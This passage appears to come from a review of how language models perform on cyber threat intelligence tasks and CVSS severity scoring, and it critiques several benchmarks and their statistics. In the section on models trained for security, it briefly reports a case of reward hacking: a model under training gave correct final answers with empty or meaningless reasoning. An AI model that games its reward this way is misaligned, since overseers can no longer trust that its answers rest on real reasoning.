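| Multiple-choice knowledge | 85% | 89% | 92% | – |
| Attack technique | 52% | 76% | 76% | 80% |
| Weakness type | 71% | 71% | 72% | – |
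| Threat group | 35% | 31% | 39% | 63% |
| Mitigations | 20% | 28% | 33% | 52% |

These were the best results when the benchmark appeared, but they are only a baseline for the models of late 2026. GPT-5 also had some advantage because it wrote the knowledge questions and the attack scenarios. The knowledge questions may also be too easy because reviewers rechecked only the ones that GPT-5 or a Gemini Pro model had got wrong, and removed 279 of those as ambiguous or incomplete.

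From GPT-4o to GPT-5, accuracy on attack techniques rose by 24 points, while accuracy on weakness types hardly changed. The labels may be one reason for the limited accuracy on weakness types. CWE has more than 900 entries, some of which are broader versions of others, and the scoring accepts only the exact entry that the database lists. A model that answers with the broader category for a memory error gets no credit, even though an analyst might accept that answer.

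The mitigation scores have a similar problem. In one item, an intruder plugs a small remote-control device into a computer. GPT-5 recommended network segmentation, which would stop the intruder from reaching the device, but MITRE's answer is to limit hardware installation. GPT-5's suggestion is reasonable, so a low mitigation score partly measures disagreement with MITRE's list.

Naming the group behind an attack is hard because different groups share tools and methods, and a short list of behaviours may fit several of them. The test has only 100 items, so GPT-5's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 30% to 49%, and its four-point lead over GPT-4o is weak evidence that it is the better model.

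### What outside sources add

Web search helped GPT-5 most with threat groups and mitigations. Alam and colleagues had reworded the source material to keep a simple search from finding the answer, but some clues remained. The APT41 item still contains the malware names and several of the attackers' web addresses, which lead to published reports about the group. In the remote-control example, GPT-5 with search cited MITRE's page on the technique, which includes the recommended defence. Analysts look things up in the same way, so the gain is useful in practice, but it is weaker evidence of whether the model could identify the group behind an attack that nobody has yet written about.

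Another way to supply outside knowledge is retrieval, where software searches a fixed collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt. In *CTIConnect*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, the newest of which was GPT-5, access to the main security catalogues and 321 threat reports.

Basic retrieval represents the meaning of each text as a list of numbers and finds the documents closest to the question. It often fails because reports and catalogues use different words. A report may say that attackers "harvested credentials from memory", while ATT&CK lists this as "LSASS Memory", after the Windows process that holds the credentials. When GPT-5 had to list all the techniques in a report passage, its F1 was 83% without retrieval and 74% with it. Some of the retrieved techniques were wrong, and GPT-5 included them in its answer.

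Cheng and colleagues got better results by having the model split the passage into single actions, restate each in ATT&CK's vocabulary and search for each one separately. This raised GPT-5's F1 to 90%. The average gain was smaller, with the ten models scoring 54% without retrieval, 54% with basic retrieval and 60% with the improved version.

Retrieval can also connect reports that an analyst might not think to read together. Starting from a 2023 report on the Magniber ransomware, Cheng and colleagues' system found a 2021 report about the same malware using a different Windows flaw, and a 2017 report about attacks in South Korea. It linked them by extracting the names in each report and merging aliases such as APT29, Cozy Bear and Nobelium. This method raised the average score over basic retrieval from 52% to 64% for profiles of threat groups, but only from 35% to 39% for histories of malware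 families.

The largest gains reported in *CTIConnect* are harder to believe. On tasks that link entries in one catalogue to entries in another, average scores rose from under 5% without retrieval to about 96% with the improved method. One of these tasks is mapping a CVE to its weakness type. GPT-5 scored 15% on it without retrieval, and 72% on nearly the same task in AthenaBench. The items and prompts differ, but a gap that large suggests that the *CTIConnect* scores without retrieval are too low and the reported gains therefore too high.

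### Triage, search and drafting

Benchmark items are short, and someone has already selected the relevant facts. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses material from the daily work of a threat intelligence team at a large technology company. The team decides which articles deserve attention, searches for more information and then drafts a report. The tested models are old (GPT-4o, o3-mini and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini), so the results are out of date, but few other tests cover the whole process.

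For triage, each of the four models accepted or rejected 488 articles. The published rates imply that the analysts had accepted 99. Using short descriptions, GPT-4o accepted 98 of those 99 and 175 that the analysts had rejected, for a precision of 36%. Despite the low precision, a team that relied on GPT-4o would have had 273 articles to read instead of 488 and would have missed one that the analysts had accepted. All four models were less precise when given the full articles, which fits the earlier finding that models struggle to separate a report's subject from its background.

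The models also gave each accepted article a priority from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Under the team's rules, a phishing campaign against several countries gets a 1, and new malware on a single system gets a 3. The models matched the analysts' exact score 55–60% of the time.

In the search stage, GPT-4o found an average of 3.5 web pages with new information per incident, and o3-mini found 3.0. The two fine-tuned models found 0.4 and 0.2. Chen and colleagues suggest that those models already contained more information about the incidents and so had less need to search. Fine-tuning may equally have made them worse at searching, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

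The models were much better at some parts of drafting than at others. When GPT-4o extracted malicious addresses and file fingerprints, 82% of its answers were correct. For ATT&CK techniques, its precision was 28% and its recall 23%. It chose the right technique for 52% of AthenaBench's scenarios, which are two or three sentences long and describe one technique each. A real article may describe many techniques, mixed with other material, and an analyst has to decide which are worth recording.

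The models explained how an attack happened better than they described who was behind it. Chen and colleagues calibrated a model judge against experts and used it to score the text from 1 to 5. GPT-4o averaged 3.7 for the relevance of its explanations of the cause and 1.5 for its profiles of threat groups. For one group, WIRTE, a model wrote little beyond the group's links to Hamas, while the experts wanted its history, usual victims and methods.

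Chen and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuning greatly improves these profiles, but the evidence is doubtful. The profile scores of the fine-tuned GPT-4o and the unrelated o3-mini match to within 0.001 on all six criteria, so one set is probably a copy of the other.

The team's own system adds web searches, checks against databases such as VirusTotal, and feedback from analysts. Chen and colleagues write that it raised precision on malicious addresses and files by 26 percentage points, but their table shows gains of only 2 to 5. For techniques, it raised o3-mini's precision from 35% to 42% and lowered its recall from 18% to 16%. The system was more clearly useful for checking an analyst's work. In one case it flagged that many MikroTik routers had shipped with a built-in administrator account and a blank password, which the attackers had exploited. The analyst had missed this after reading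 several articles on the case.

In threat hunting, a model has even less information to start from, because it must search for signs of an attack without a report describing one. None of the five models tested in the *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (2026) passed. The best met the required standard for 5 of 13 attacker tactics, and the other four met it for none.

### Ranking incidents by severity

Analysts must also decide which incidents to handle first. *Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination* (Wang, Kurfalı and Iacovazzi, 2025) uses incident records from MISP, a platform where organizations share threat information. Experts had rated each incident high, medium or low. Roughly, "high" means a credible and possibly sophisticated threat with severe consequences, such as an attack through an unknown vulnerability, and "low" means weak evidence or common malware with limited effects.

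Without fine-tuning, two Llama models rated incidents correctly 24–32% of the time, with a macro-F1 of 23–28%. Always answering "low" would have been correct 68% of the time, with a macro-F1 of 27%. The models tended to rate incidents too highly, and if most minor incidents are rated medium or high, the ratings don't help analysts find the urgent ones.

Fine-tuning on 111 incidents from each level corrected much of this. Llama 3.3 70B reached an accuracy of 70% and a macro-F1 of 57%. On the 486 test incidents, that is only about ten more correct answers than always choosing "low", but the model now identified some of the serious cases. When Wang and colleagues instead used the unbalanced set of all 1,136 training incidents, most of them low, the models answered "low" more than 90% of the time.

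Wang and colleagues also converted the records from JSON, a data format full of brackets and quotation marks, into plain text with headings. This raised macro-F1 for every model they compared in detail, both before and after fine-tuning.

These results cover only models with freely available weights, so they don't show how well the leading commercial models would do. A more capable model might not overcome the main difficulty, which is that the labels come from many organizations that may not agree on what counts as "high". A model can learn how these organizations assign labels only from examples, so a company that wants a model to rank its incidents should probably fine-tune or test it on its own past decisions.

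### Models trained for security

Several groups have trained small general models further on security material. Cisco started its Foundation-Sec models from Llama 3.1 8B and trained them on 8 billion tokens of security text before any training on specific tasks. Minerva also starts from small general models, but its training relies on the fact that a program can check the answers to catalogue tasks.

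Alam, Piplai and colleagues (2026), in *Minerva*, collected 32,000 training examples from 16 tasks, such as matching a CVE to a weakness type or an attack scenario to defences. Training on each question has four steps:

1. The model writes eight answers.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each and compares it with the correct one. It gives a reward between 0 and 1, with part credit on some tasks for an answer that is nearly right.
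3. The program compares each reward with the others in the group.
4. Training makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison in the third step uses the formula

$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_j$ is the reward for answer $j$ (the full version adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer then gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

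If all eight answers are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens often with rare catalogue entries. A model with a 5% chance of being right on each attempt will get all eight wrong about 66% of the time ($0.95^8$). In these cases, Minerva shows the model the correct answer as a hint and asks for a short justification. Software discards justifications that are poor or that reveal the hint. The model then trains on the rest as responses to the original question, without the hint.

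The next table compares models on four AthenaBench tasks. The first four models all have 8 billion parameters and come from the Llama 3.1 family. The GPT-5 results are the earlier ones without web search.

| Model | Knowledge | Attack technique | Weakness type | Mitigations (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 17% | 48% | 7% |
| Llama-Primus | 77% | 34% | 56% | 8% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | 77% | 39% | 61% | 15% |
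| Minerva | 74% | 48% | 69% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 76% | 72% | 33% |

Minerva, a small model, nearly matches GPT-5 on weakness types and beats it on mitigations. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer Cisco model reached 75% accuracy on CTIBench's version of the weakness-type task, higher than all 18 models it was compared with, including the GPT-5 family. It scored 70% on more recent vulnerabilities.

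Minerva's lead on mitigations probably comes from learning MITRE's conventions. Its training examples and the test items both derive from ATT&CK, so it was trained on many of the links between techniques and defences, even though the scenarios were new. GPT-5 had to infer which defences MITRE lists. When given web search, it could look them up and scored 52%, ahead of Minerva.

Results on other tasks support this explanation. The Llama version of Minerva gained an average of 25 points over the original model on the four kinds of task it was trained on, and 5 points on the other eight tests. Security training made little difference on one of those eight, the part of CyberSOCEval that tests how well models understand threat reports, where the original Llama scored 64.8, Minerva 64.7 and Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct 67.9.

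Another weakness of training on checkable answers is that the program checks only the final answer. During Cisco's training, the model began to give correct answers with empty or meaningless reasoning, sometimes just the word "No". Yang and colleagues added a penalty for reasoning that was missing, very short or repetitive. The penalty restores the form of an explanation, but an analyst checking the model's work also needs the answer to be based on that explanation, which the penalty doesn't ensure.

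### Why the judgements go wrong

*Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared general and security-specialised models on a wider set of 28 tasks. The best general model beat the best specialised one on 23 of them. The specialised models did better on a few, including building timelines of events and recognising when attackers reuse servers. The paper also lists recommending patches as a strength of the specialised models, but in its table the best general model scored higher on that task, with an F1 of 72% compared with 64% for the best specialised one.

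Scores on apparently similar tasks can differ widely. GPT-5 linked activity to the right threat group in 89% of Meng and colleagues' cases, compared with 39% on AthenaBench. AthenaBench removes the group's name and other obvious clues, which may explain much of the gap.

With human reviewers guiding the process, Meng and colleagues sorted the failures into three causes. The percentages are shares of all the cases in their dataset, and one case can have several causes:

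| Cause | General models | Security agents |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory sources | 36% | 26% |
| Poor generalization to new threats | 34% | 31% |
| Misleading associations | 20% | 12% |

A misleading association is a resemblance that the model mistakes for evidence. In one example, an agent attributed suspicious network traffic to the QakBot malware because the indicators looked similar, but the traffic came from IcedID. Contradictory sources caused a different error when two reports on one incident named different groups, TA577 and TA551, and the agent linked the incident to both. In an example of poor generalization, an agent recommended a defence against Cobalt Strike, which the attackers had already replaced with a newer tool.

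Better retrieval could help with the last example if it finds an up-to-date report. But it could make the second problem worse, since using more sources means more contradictions, and the model has to choose which to rely on.

The security agents had fewer failures of all three kinds than the general models, but only slightly fewer on new threats. Within that category, they made a mistake that Meng and colleagues call overfitted reasoning in 18% of cases, compared with 3% for the general models. Specialised training may therefore help a system recognise familiar attacks but also make it more likely to mistake a new attack for a familiar one.

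## How accurately do models score the severity of a vulnerability?

A small language model trained on past ratings puts about 70% of new vulnerabilities in the right severity tier and gets all eight CVSS ratings right for about half of them. A TF-IDF classifier scores only a few points lower. General models such as GPT-5 clearly beat guesswork on most of the ratings without this training, but the available results don't show that they outperform the best trained models. In the most careful test, the trained models rated far too many vulnerabilities Critical, the tier that security teams usually patch first.

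### The end of routine scoring

Since 15 April 2026, NIST has scored only high-priority vulnerabilities, a change it made after years of rapid growth in submissions. *NIST Updates NVD Operations to Address Record CVE Growth* (NIST, 2026) reports that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025 and were nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier. NIST's analysts processed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but the backlog still grew. NIST's Harold Booth told a conference on the day the change took effect, "Our ability to keep up is just not there" (*NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

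Bugs found by AI add to the number of new CVE records. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, counted 89,749 new records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. At least 2,290 of the 2026 records list an AI system as the finder, compared with 268 in all of 2025. Even at its record 2025 pace, NIST could have scored fewer than half of the 2026 records.

A CVE that doesn't meet NIST's new criteria still appears in the database, but it is labeled "lowest priority" and has no NIST score. Users can email NIST to request a score. NIST has also stopped routinely adding a score when the organization that submitted the CVE has already provided one. It moved the backlog from before March 2026 into a "not scheduled" category. A low-priority vulnerability may therefore have no score, or a score from its submitter, which can be the company that made the faulty software.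 NIST says it is developing automated systems for the longer term.

### From eight ratings to one score

In CVSS version 3.1, seven of the eight ratings have a numerical weight for each possible value:

| Rating | What it describes | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Where the attacker must be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
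| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether someone else has to do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage reaches beyond the vulnerable component | Unchanged or changed, no weight |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | How badly the attack harms each property | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

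If the scope is "changed", the weights for low and high privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.50. Ma and colleagues set out the full formula in an appendix. It first combines the three impact ratings into an impact sub-score (ISS) and multiplies the weights of the first four ratings to get the exploitability:

$$\text{ISS}=1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)$$

$$\text{Exploitability}=8.22\times AV\times AC\times PR\times UI$$

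The impact then depends on the scope:

$$\text{Impact}=\begin{cases}6.42\times\text{ISS} & \text{scope unchanged}\\[4pt] 7.52\,(\text{ISS}-0.029)-3.25\,(\text{ISS}-0.02)^{15} & \text{scope changed}\end{cases}$$

If the impact is zero or less, the score is 0. Otherwise the calculator adds impact and exploitability, multiplies the sum by 1.08 if the scope has changed, caps the result at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place.

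Take a flaw that an attacker can exploit over the network, with low complexity, unchanged scope and high impact on all three properties. Its ISS is 1 − 0.44³ ≈ 0.915, so its impact is 6.42 × 0.915 ≈ 5.873. The score then depends on the privileges and the user action that the attack requires:

| What the attack requires | Exploitability | Sum with impact | Score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privileges, no user action | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.887 | 9.760 | 9.8 | Critical |
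| High privileges, no user action | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.27 × 0.85 ≈ 1.235 | 7.108 | 7.2 | High |
| No privileges, a user's action | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.835 | 8.708 | 8.8 | High |

Ordinary rounding would have given 7.1 and 8.7 for the last two. Low scores run up to 3.9, Medium up to 6.9 and High up to 8.9, so the Critical tier starts at 9.0. A change in any one of the first four ratings would take this flaw out of the Critical tier. Lowering one of the three impact ratings from high to none would keep it there, with a score of 9.1.

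A model can therefore get seven ratings right and still choose the wrong severity tier. In the study by Dixit and colleagues, this happened with CVE-2024-0003, a flaw in a storage product that lets a malicious user create a privileged account through a remote administrative service. The NVD's analysts apparently concluded that only someone with high privileges could reach such a service, so they scored the flaw 7.2. The model rated it as requiring no privileges and predicted 9.8. It also predicted 9.8 for CVE-2024-0008, which concerns login sessions that don't expire in a firewall's management interface. The NVD's score is 8.8 because its analysts rated user interaction as necessary, although the description doesn't mention any.

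### A test on the following year's vulnerabilities

The same flaw often turns up in several products, and the vulnerability descriptions may be nearly identical even if they appeared weeks apart. If researchers divide the entries at random, the test set can contain near-copies of the training examples. Dixit and colleagues avoided this by splitting the data by date. They trained on CVEs from 2022 and 2023 and tested on all 36,325 usable ones from 2024. Phi-3.5-mini's original training data ended in October 2023, so the model could not have seen the test entries during its original training either.

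The TF-IDF system used a separate classifier for each of the eight ratings, and code then calculated the score. Phi-3.5-mini wrote the eight ratings, the weakness type, the score and the tier, in that order.

| Result on 2024 vulnerabilities | TF-IDF | Fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct severity tier | 67.1% | 69.9% |
| Macro-F1 over the four tiers | 51.6% | 55.7% |
| All eight ratings correct | 44.1% | 48.8% |
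| Average error in the score, in points | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Share of Critical vulnerabilities found | 73.3% | 76.9% |
| Share of Low vulnerabilities found | 6.2% | 11.4% |

Always answering "Medium" would have given the right tier for 48.6% of the vulnerabilities, so both systems learned a good deal from the descriptions. Phi led by 2.8 points, or about 1,000 more correct tiers over the year. With so many test cases, this lead is unlikely to be due to chance (the 95% interval is 2.4 to 3.1 points). But Dixit and colleagues trained each system only once and tested on a single year, so the interval doesn't cover differences between training runs or between years.

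Phi was also slightly more accurate on weakness types, with 70.9% correct compared with 67.2% for the TF-IDF classifier. Part of this difference comes from rare types. The classifier could choose only among the 100 most common types, so it got all 3,023 vulnerabilities with other types wrong, while Phi got 7% of them right.

Running time is hardly a reason to prefer TF-IDF here. Phi needed about half a second per vulnerability on a single Apple computer. Lbath and colleagues measured almost 17,000 new records in October 2026, and at that rate Phi would process each day's entries in less than five minutes.

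The two systems also make somewhat different mistakes. At least one of them had the right tier for 75.8% of the vulnerabilities. Dixit and colleagues did not build a system that chooses between the two answers, but its accuracy could be at most 75.8%, and only if it picked the right answer every time either system had it.

Phi got exactly one rating in the vector wrong in 25.5% of cases, most often the privileges required (38% of those cases). Some of these ratings are disputable because human raters disagree about them.

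### Too many Critical ratings and too few Low ones

Phi rated 7,568 vulnerabilities Critical, while the NVD had rated 4,800. Only 48.7% of Phi's Critical ratings were correct, and it missed about 1,100 of the vulnerabilities the NVD had rated Critical. A team that used Phi's ratings to decide what to patch first would have about 58% more urgent cases than if it used the NVD's.

Most of the excess comes from scores of 9.8, which Phi predicted for 20.0% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 10.5% in the NVD. When a description left out a limiting condition, the model tended to score the vulnerability as if there were none. It predicted that attackers needed no privileges in 60.1% of cases, compared with 50.4% in the NVD, and that the attack complexity was low in 98.2%, compared with 94.3%.

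The TF-IDF system also overrates severity, and calculating the score from its predicted ratings with the scoring formula makes this worse. When the classifier predicted the tier directly, it found 50.7% of the Critical vulnerabilities. With the formula it found 73.3%, but the share of its Critical predictions that were correct fell from 52.1% to 45.4%. This is probably because the system picks the most probable value for each rating separately, and the most common values together often produce a score of 9.8. A simple regression that predicted the score directly overestimated it by only 0.08 points on average, compared with 0.33 for the formula, because it could choose an intermediate score when the evidence was mixed. Its average error was slightly larger, though, at 0.98 points. Dixit and colleagues recommend the formula unless a team cares more about avoiding false alarms than about missing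 Critical vulnerabilities, and they advise checking any predicted 9.8 before prioritizing it.

Phi correctly classified only about one in nine Low vulnerabilities, which are rare. Its average error on them was 2.90 points, compared with 0.53 on Critical ones. For example, it predicted 7.8 for a heap overflow in the robot-programming software RoboDK, which the NVD scores at 3.3. Heap overflows often let attackers run their own code, but the description of this one says only that the application may crash. Giving rare tiers more weight in training raised the TF-IDF system's recall on Low from 6.2% to 19.2%. Dixit and colleagues did not try the equivalent with Phi.

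Both systems are less accurate on very short descriptions. Phi predicted the correct severity tier for 61.7% of the shortest quarter of descriptions (up to 194 characters), compared with 74.4% of the third quarter and 73.9% of the longest. Microsoft's entry for CVE-2024-0057, for example, only names three products and calls the flaw a "Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability". A model can only estimate its severity from how analysts have rated similar Microsoft flaws. Phi's lead over TF-IDF was about the same for short and long descriptions, so its greater capacity did not make up for the missing facts.

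### Why code should calculate the score

Dixit and colleagues also tested Phi-3.5-mini without fine-tuning on a random sample of 2,000 vulnerabilities. The prompt asked for the eight ratings, the score and the tier. The score matched the one the formula gives for the model's own ratings in only 3.4% of replies, and the tier matched the model's own score in only 37.0%.

The formula involves several multiplications and an unusual rounding rule, and people use a calculator for it too. A language model that answers immediately has no chance to do the arithmetic, so it writes a number that looks plausible for the kind of flaw described. The untuned Phi labeled 62% of the 2,000 sampled vulnerabilities Critical and only 9 of them Medium. Applying the formula to its own ratings gives 3% Critical and 57% Medium.

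Using code to calculate the severity tier from the model's ratings raised accuracy from 20.8% to 43.5%, still below the 47.5% that always answering "Medium" would have achieved. Code can't correct wrong ratings, and the model got all eight right for only 2.4% of the vulnerabilities. The average error in the score grew from 1.58 points when the model guessed it to 2.08 when code calculated it from the ratings.

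After fine-tuning, the written score agreed with the ratings in 99.8% of cases. The model had seen 40,000 examples in which the score followed the ratings, and there are only 2,592 possible vectors, so it could learn which score goes with which vector without doing the calculation. An error rate of 0.2% would still produce about 70 wrong scores a year. The calculator that Dixit and colleagues wrote reproduced the NVD's score for all 86,870 vulnerabilities in their data. It also lets an analyst correct one rating and see the new score immediately.

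Phi-3.5-mini is a 2024 model with 3.8 billion parameters, so these failures are weak evidence of how the frontier models of late 2026 would perform, since those can work through a calculation before answering or run a calculator. The fine-tuned result is more informative because it shows what a team can achieve with cheap hardware and public data.

### GPT-5 and five other general models

Jafarikhah and colleagues tested six larger models on more than 31,000 vulnerabilities published from 2019 to 2024: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-3, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each model two worked examples and asked it for the eight ratings but no overall score, which avoids the arithmetic problem.

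The fairest baseline for each rating is to choose its most common value every time. The table shows that baseline, the two most accurate models and the least accurate one:

| Rating | Most common value | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5's lead over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | 72.7% | 88.0% | 89.4% | 79.3% | 15.3 points |
| Attack complexity | 83.9% | 84.7% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 0.8 |
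| Privileges required | 49.5% | 71.6% | 69.7% | 58.7% | 22.1 |
| User interaction | 63.3% | 89.0% | 87.9% | 77.7% | 25.7 |
| Scope | 67.8% | 76.7% | 71.3% | 69.5% | 8.8 |
| Confidentiality | 45.4% | 76.1% | 74.0% | 56.5% | 30.7 |
| Integrity | 37.3% | 78.1% | 75.4% | 55.7% | 40.8 |
| Availability | 39.7% | 68.0% | 66.1% | 51.1% | 28.3 |
| Average | 57.4% | 79.0% | 76.7% | 65.8% | 21.6 |

GPT-5's 84.7% on attack complexity is barely above the baseline of always answering "low", even though it is one of the model's higher scores. The other five models all score below that baseline. GPT-5's 68.0% on availability is the lowest figure in its column, but it is well above the baseline for that metric.

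(The published average for Grok-3, 66.38%, is identical to DeepSeek-R1's and seems to be a copying error. Grok's eight results average 72.6%, well ahead of DeepSeek.)

Jafarikhah and colleagues don't report how often a model got all eight ratings right, so the best way to compare their results with those of Dixit and colleagues is the average share of correct ratings. GPT-5 averaged 79.0% in Jafarikhah and colleagues' test, while TF-IDF averaged 86.9% and the fine-tuned Phi 87.9% in Dixit and colleagues' 2024 test. The tests covered different vulnerabilities, and Dixit and colleagues took the correct ratings from NIST, while Jafarikhah and colleagues took them from the public CVE List. The 2024 test was also easier, since always choosing the most common value for each rating would have been right 62.4% of the time. But TF-IDF beat that baseline by 24.5 percentage points, slightly more than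 GPT-5's 21.6-point lead over the baseline in its own test.

The word-counting classifier learned from 40,000 examples how NIST's analysts rate particular kinds of descriptions, while GPT-5 was given two examples, so the result doesn't show that the classifier understands vulnerabilities better. Much of CVSS scoring consists of following the analysts' habits, which a model can't easily work out from the definitions. Neither study ran a fair test, which would fine-tune a frontier model on the same examples or at least include many similar past cases in its prompt.

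Older comparisons in the literature review by Ma and colleagues also favor trained models, though not uniformly. In one, GPT-4o with 24 examples in the prompt was off by 0.61 points on average, while two trained models were off by about 0.55 and a third by 0.76. In another, general models were better at rating the attack vector and complexity, and trained classifiers at rating the three impacts. Average errors are hard to compare across studies, partly because some tests leave out unreadable answers while others, such as the one in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), give them the maximum error.

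Memory could also have helped the general models. When Jafarikhah and colleagues added the CVE number to the prompt in a trial on 1,000 vulnerabilities, accuracy rose sharply because the models could recall the published ratings, so they removed the numbers from the main test. A model could still recognize a description it saw in training, and all of these vulnerabilities were public well before GPT-5 came out. The researchers accept that some recall is possible but doubt that it explains the results, since accuracy fell when descriptions lacked important details. Adding the affected product and the weakness type made little difference, probably because the descriptions usually contain both.

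### Why combining the models helped so little

Jafarikhah and colleagues combined the six models, which have different strengths. They trained several kinds of classifier on the models' answers and on how far the models agreed, then chose the best kind for each rating. On vulnerabilities held back for testing, the combination got 79.54% of the ratings right, compared with 78.55% for GPT-5 alone.

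Combining works when models make different mistakes, and these often made the same ones. All six gave the wrong availability rating for 28.7% of the vulnerabilities. A system that picks one of the six answers can't be right in those cases, so it could reach at most 71.3%, only about three points above GPT-5. (Jafarikhah and colleagues also write that all six were wrong about attack complexity in 17.9% of cases. This can't be true of the same data, because GPT-5 was wrong in only 15.3%.)

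They attribute the shared errors mainly to descriptions that leave out facts such as the required privileges, which no combination of models can supply. The largest gain, 3.1 points, was on scope, but even that may have little to do with combining models, because the added classifier had learned from thousands of labeled examples and GPT-5 had not. Training the same classifier on GPT-5's answers alone would have separated the effect of combining models from the effect of the labeled examples.

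Dixit and colleagues' pair of systems left more room for improvement. The share of vulnerabilities that at least one system got right was 5.9 points higher than the share the better system got right alone. A word-counting classifier and a language model may differ more in their mistakes than two general models do, although both would still lack the same facts.

### Scoring from bug reports and source code

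An official description summarizes a flaw that may already have been discussed on a public bug tracker for weeks. Ma and colleagues built a system, VPre, that predicts the severity score from those early reports. It first removes reports and sentences unrelated to security. GPT-4o-mini then rates the attack vector, complexity, privileges and user interaction, while a small fine-tuned BERT model rates the scope and the three impacts. VPre's average error on 851 test reports was 0.72 points. In the full collection, the early reports preceded the official scores by 38 days on average.

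A BERT model trained on finished NVD descriptions had an average error of 0.89 points on NVD descriptions and 1.31 on early reports. A model's accuracy on official descriptions is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on a company's own bug tracker. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) examines bug bounty reports, which cause other errors.

VPre's split of the ratings between two models is less convincing. According to the paper's supplement, the fine-tuned BERT model was more accurate than GPT-4o-mini on all eight ratings, by 4 to 19 points, including the four that VPre assigns to GPT-4o-mini. But Ma and colleagues report that the combined system beat BERT alone. It is hard to see how both results can hold for the same reports.

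A model that could predict severity from the faulty code would provide a score even earlier. Rodriguez-Cardenas, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in a case study with Cisco, *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning*. Companies often can't send unreleased code to an outside provider, so the study focused on whether small models running on a company's own machines could make these predictions. The models received C or C++ snippets of 50 to 300 characters, with up to three scored examples, and predicted the overall score. Cisco's dataset was small and confidential, so the reported tests use Big-Vul, a public collection with a similar spread of scores.

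Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues measured accuracy by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and true scores. CodeLlama2-7B, the local model they favor, had an error of about 7 in its better configurations, equivalent to missing by about 2.6 points. The cloud model GPT-4o-mini had an error of about 3.1, equivalent to missing by about 1.8 points. They conclude that the local model can approximate the cloud model's performance.

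However, GPT-4o-mini was hardly more accurate than guessing the average score for every snippet, and CodeLlama2-7B was much less accurate. The mean squared error of that constant guess equals the variance of the true scores, which was about 3.2 (a standard deviation of about 1.8). The best result from any local model, a mean squared error of 4.9 for CodeLlama2-13B on the shortest snippets, was also worse. In a separate test with all severity levels represented, GPT-4o-mini and CodeLlama2-13B almost never predicted Critical.

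Telling GPT-4o-mini to reply with only the score cut its error on short snippets from 18.2 to 3.4 when it was given no examples. Some of that gain may come from how the software found the number in longer replies.

The weak results are not surprising, because a few lines of code rarely show whether an attacker can reach them over the network or has to log in first. The models are also old, and they may even have seen some of the answers in training because Big-Vul is public. The study is a reason to doubt scoring from isolated snippets, but it gives little evidence of how well a current agent would score vulnerabilities when it can read the whole program.

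### VLAI and the effect of a random split

*VLAI* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2025) describes a fine-tuned encoder model that is already in public use. The Computer Incident Response Center Luxembourg runs a vulnerability lookup service that shows the model's predicted severity when an entry has no official score. The service collects advisories every hour from the CVE program, GitHub, Red Hat, Cisco and other sources. It retrains the model every day on about 550,000 advisories, which takes around six hours on two graphics processors. The model predicts only the severity tier, so an analyst can't see whether a Critical rating depends on, for example, an assumption about privileges that is wrong for their network.

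VLAI chose the right severity tier for 82.8% of its test set, 13 percentage points more than the fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini. But Dixit and colleagues point out that VLAI's data was split at random, so the training set contains vulnerabilities from the same period as the test set, and often in the same products. Several of its sources may also describe the same flaw under different identifiers, so one version could be in the training set and another in the test set.

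Dixit and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much a random split can inflate a model's accuracy. To choose among saved versions of Phi, they set aside a random part of the 2022 and 2023 data. On 1,000 of those vulnerabilities, the chosen version got the tier right 76.3% of the time and all eight ratings right 63.9% of the time. On the 2024 vulnerabilities, the same version scored 69.9% and 48.8%. Some of the drop may come from changes in the vulnerabilities or in how NIST's analysts rated them, but a model in real use has to handle those changes too.

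Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also tested VLAI in a setting closer to real use, having it rate recent vulnerabilities that had no score yet and later comparing its ratings with the official ones. About 85% matched, and most of the rest were one tier off. This is better evidence than the random split because the official ratings came after the predictions. However, they don't report how many vulnerabilities they checked, how many belonged to each tier or how a simple baseline would have done. If most were in one tier, the 85% could be less impressive, because always guessing that tier would also match often.

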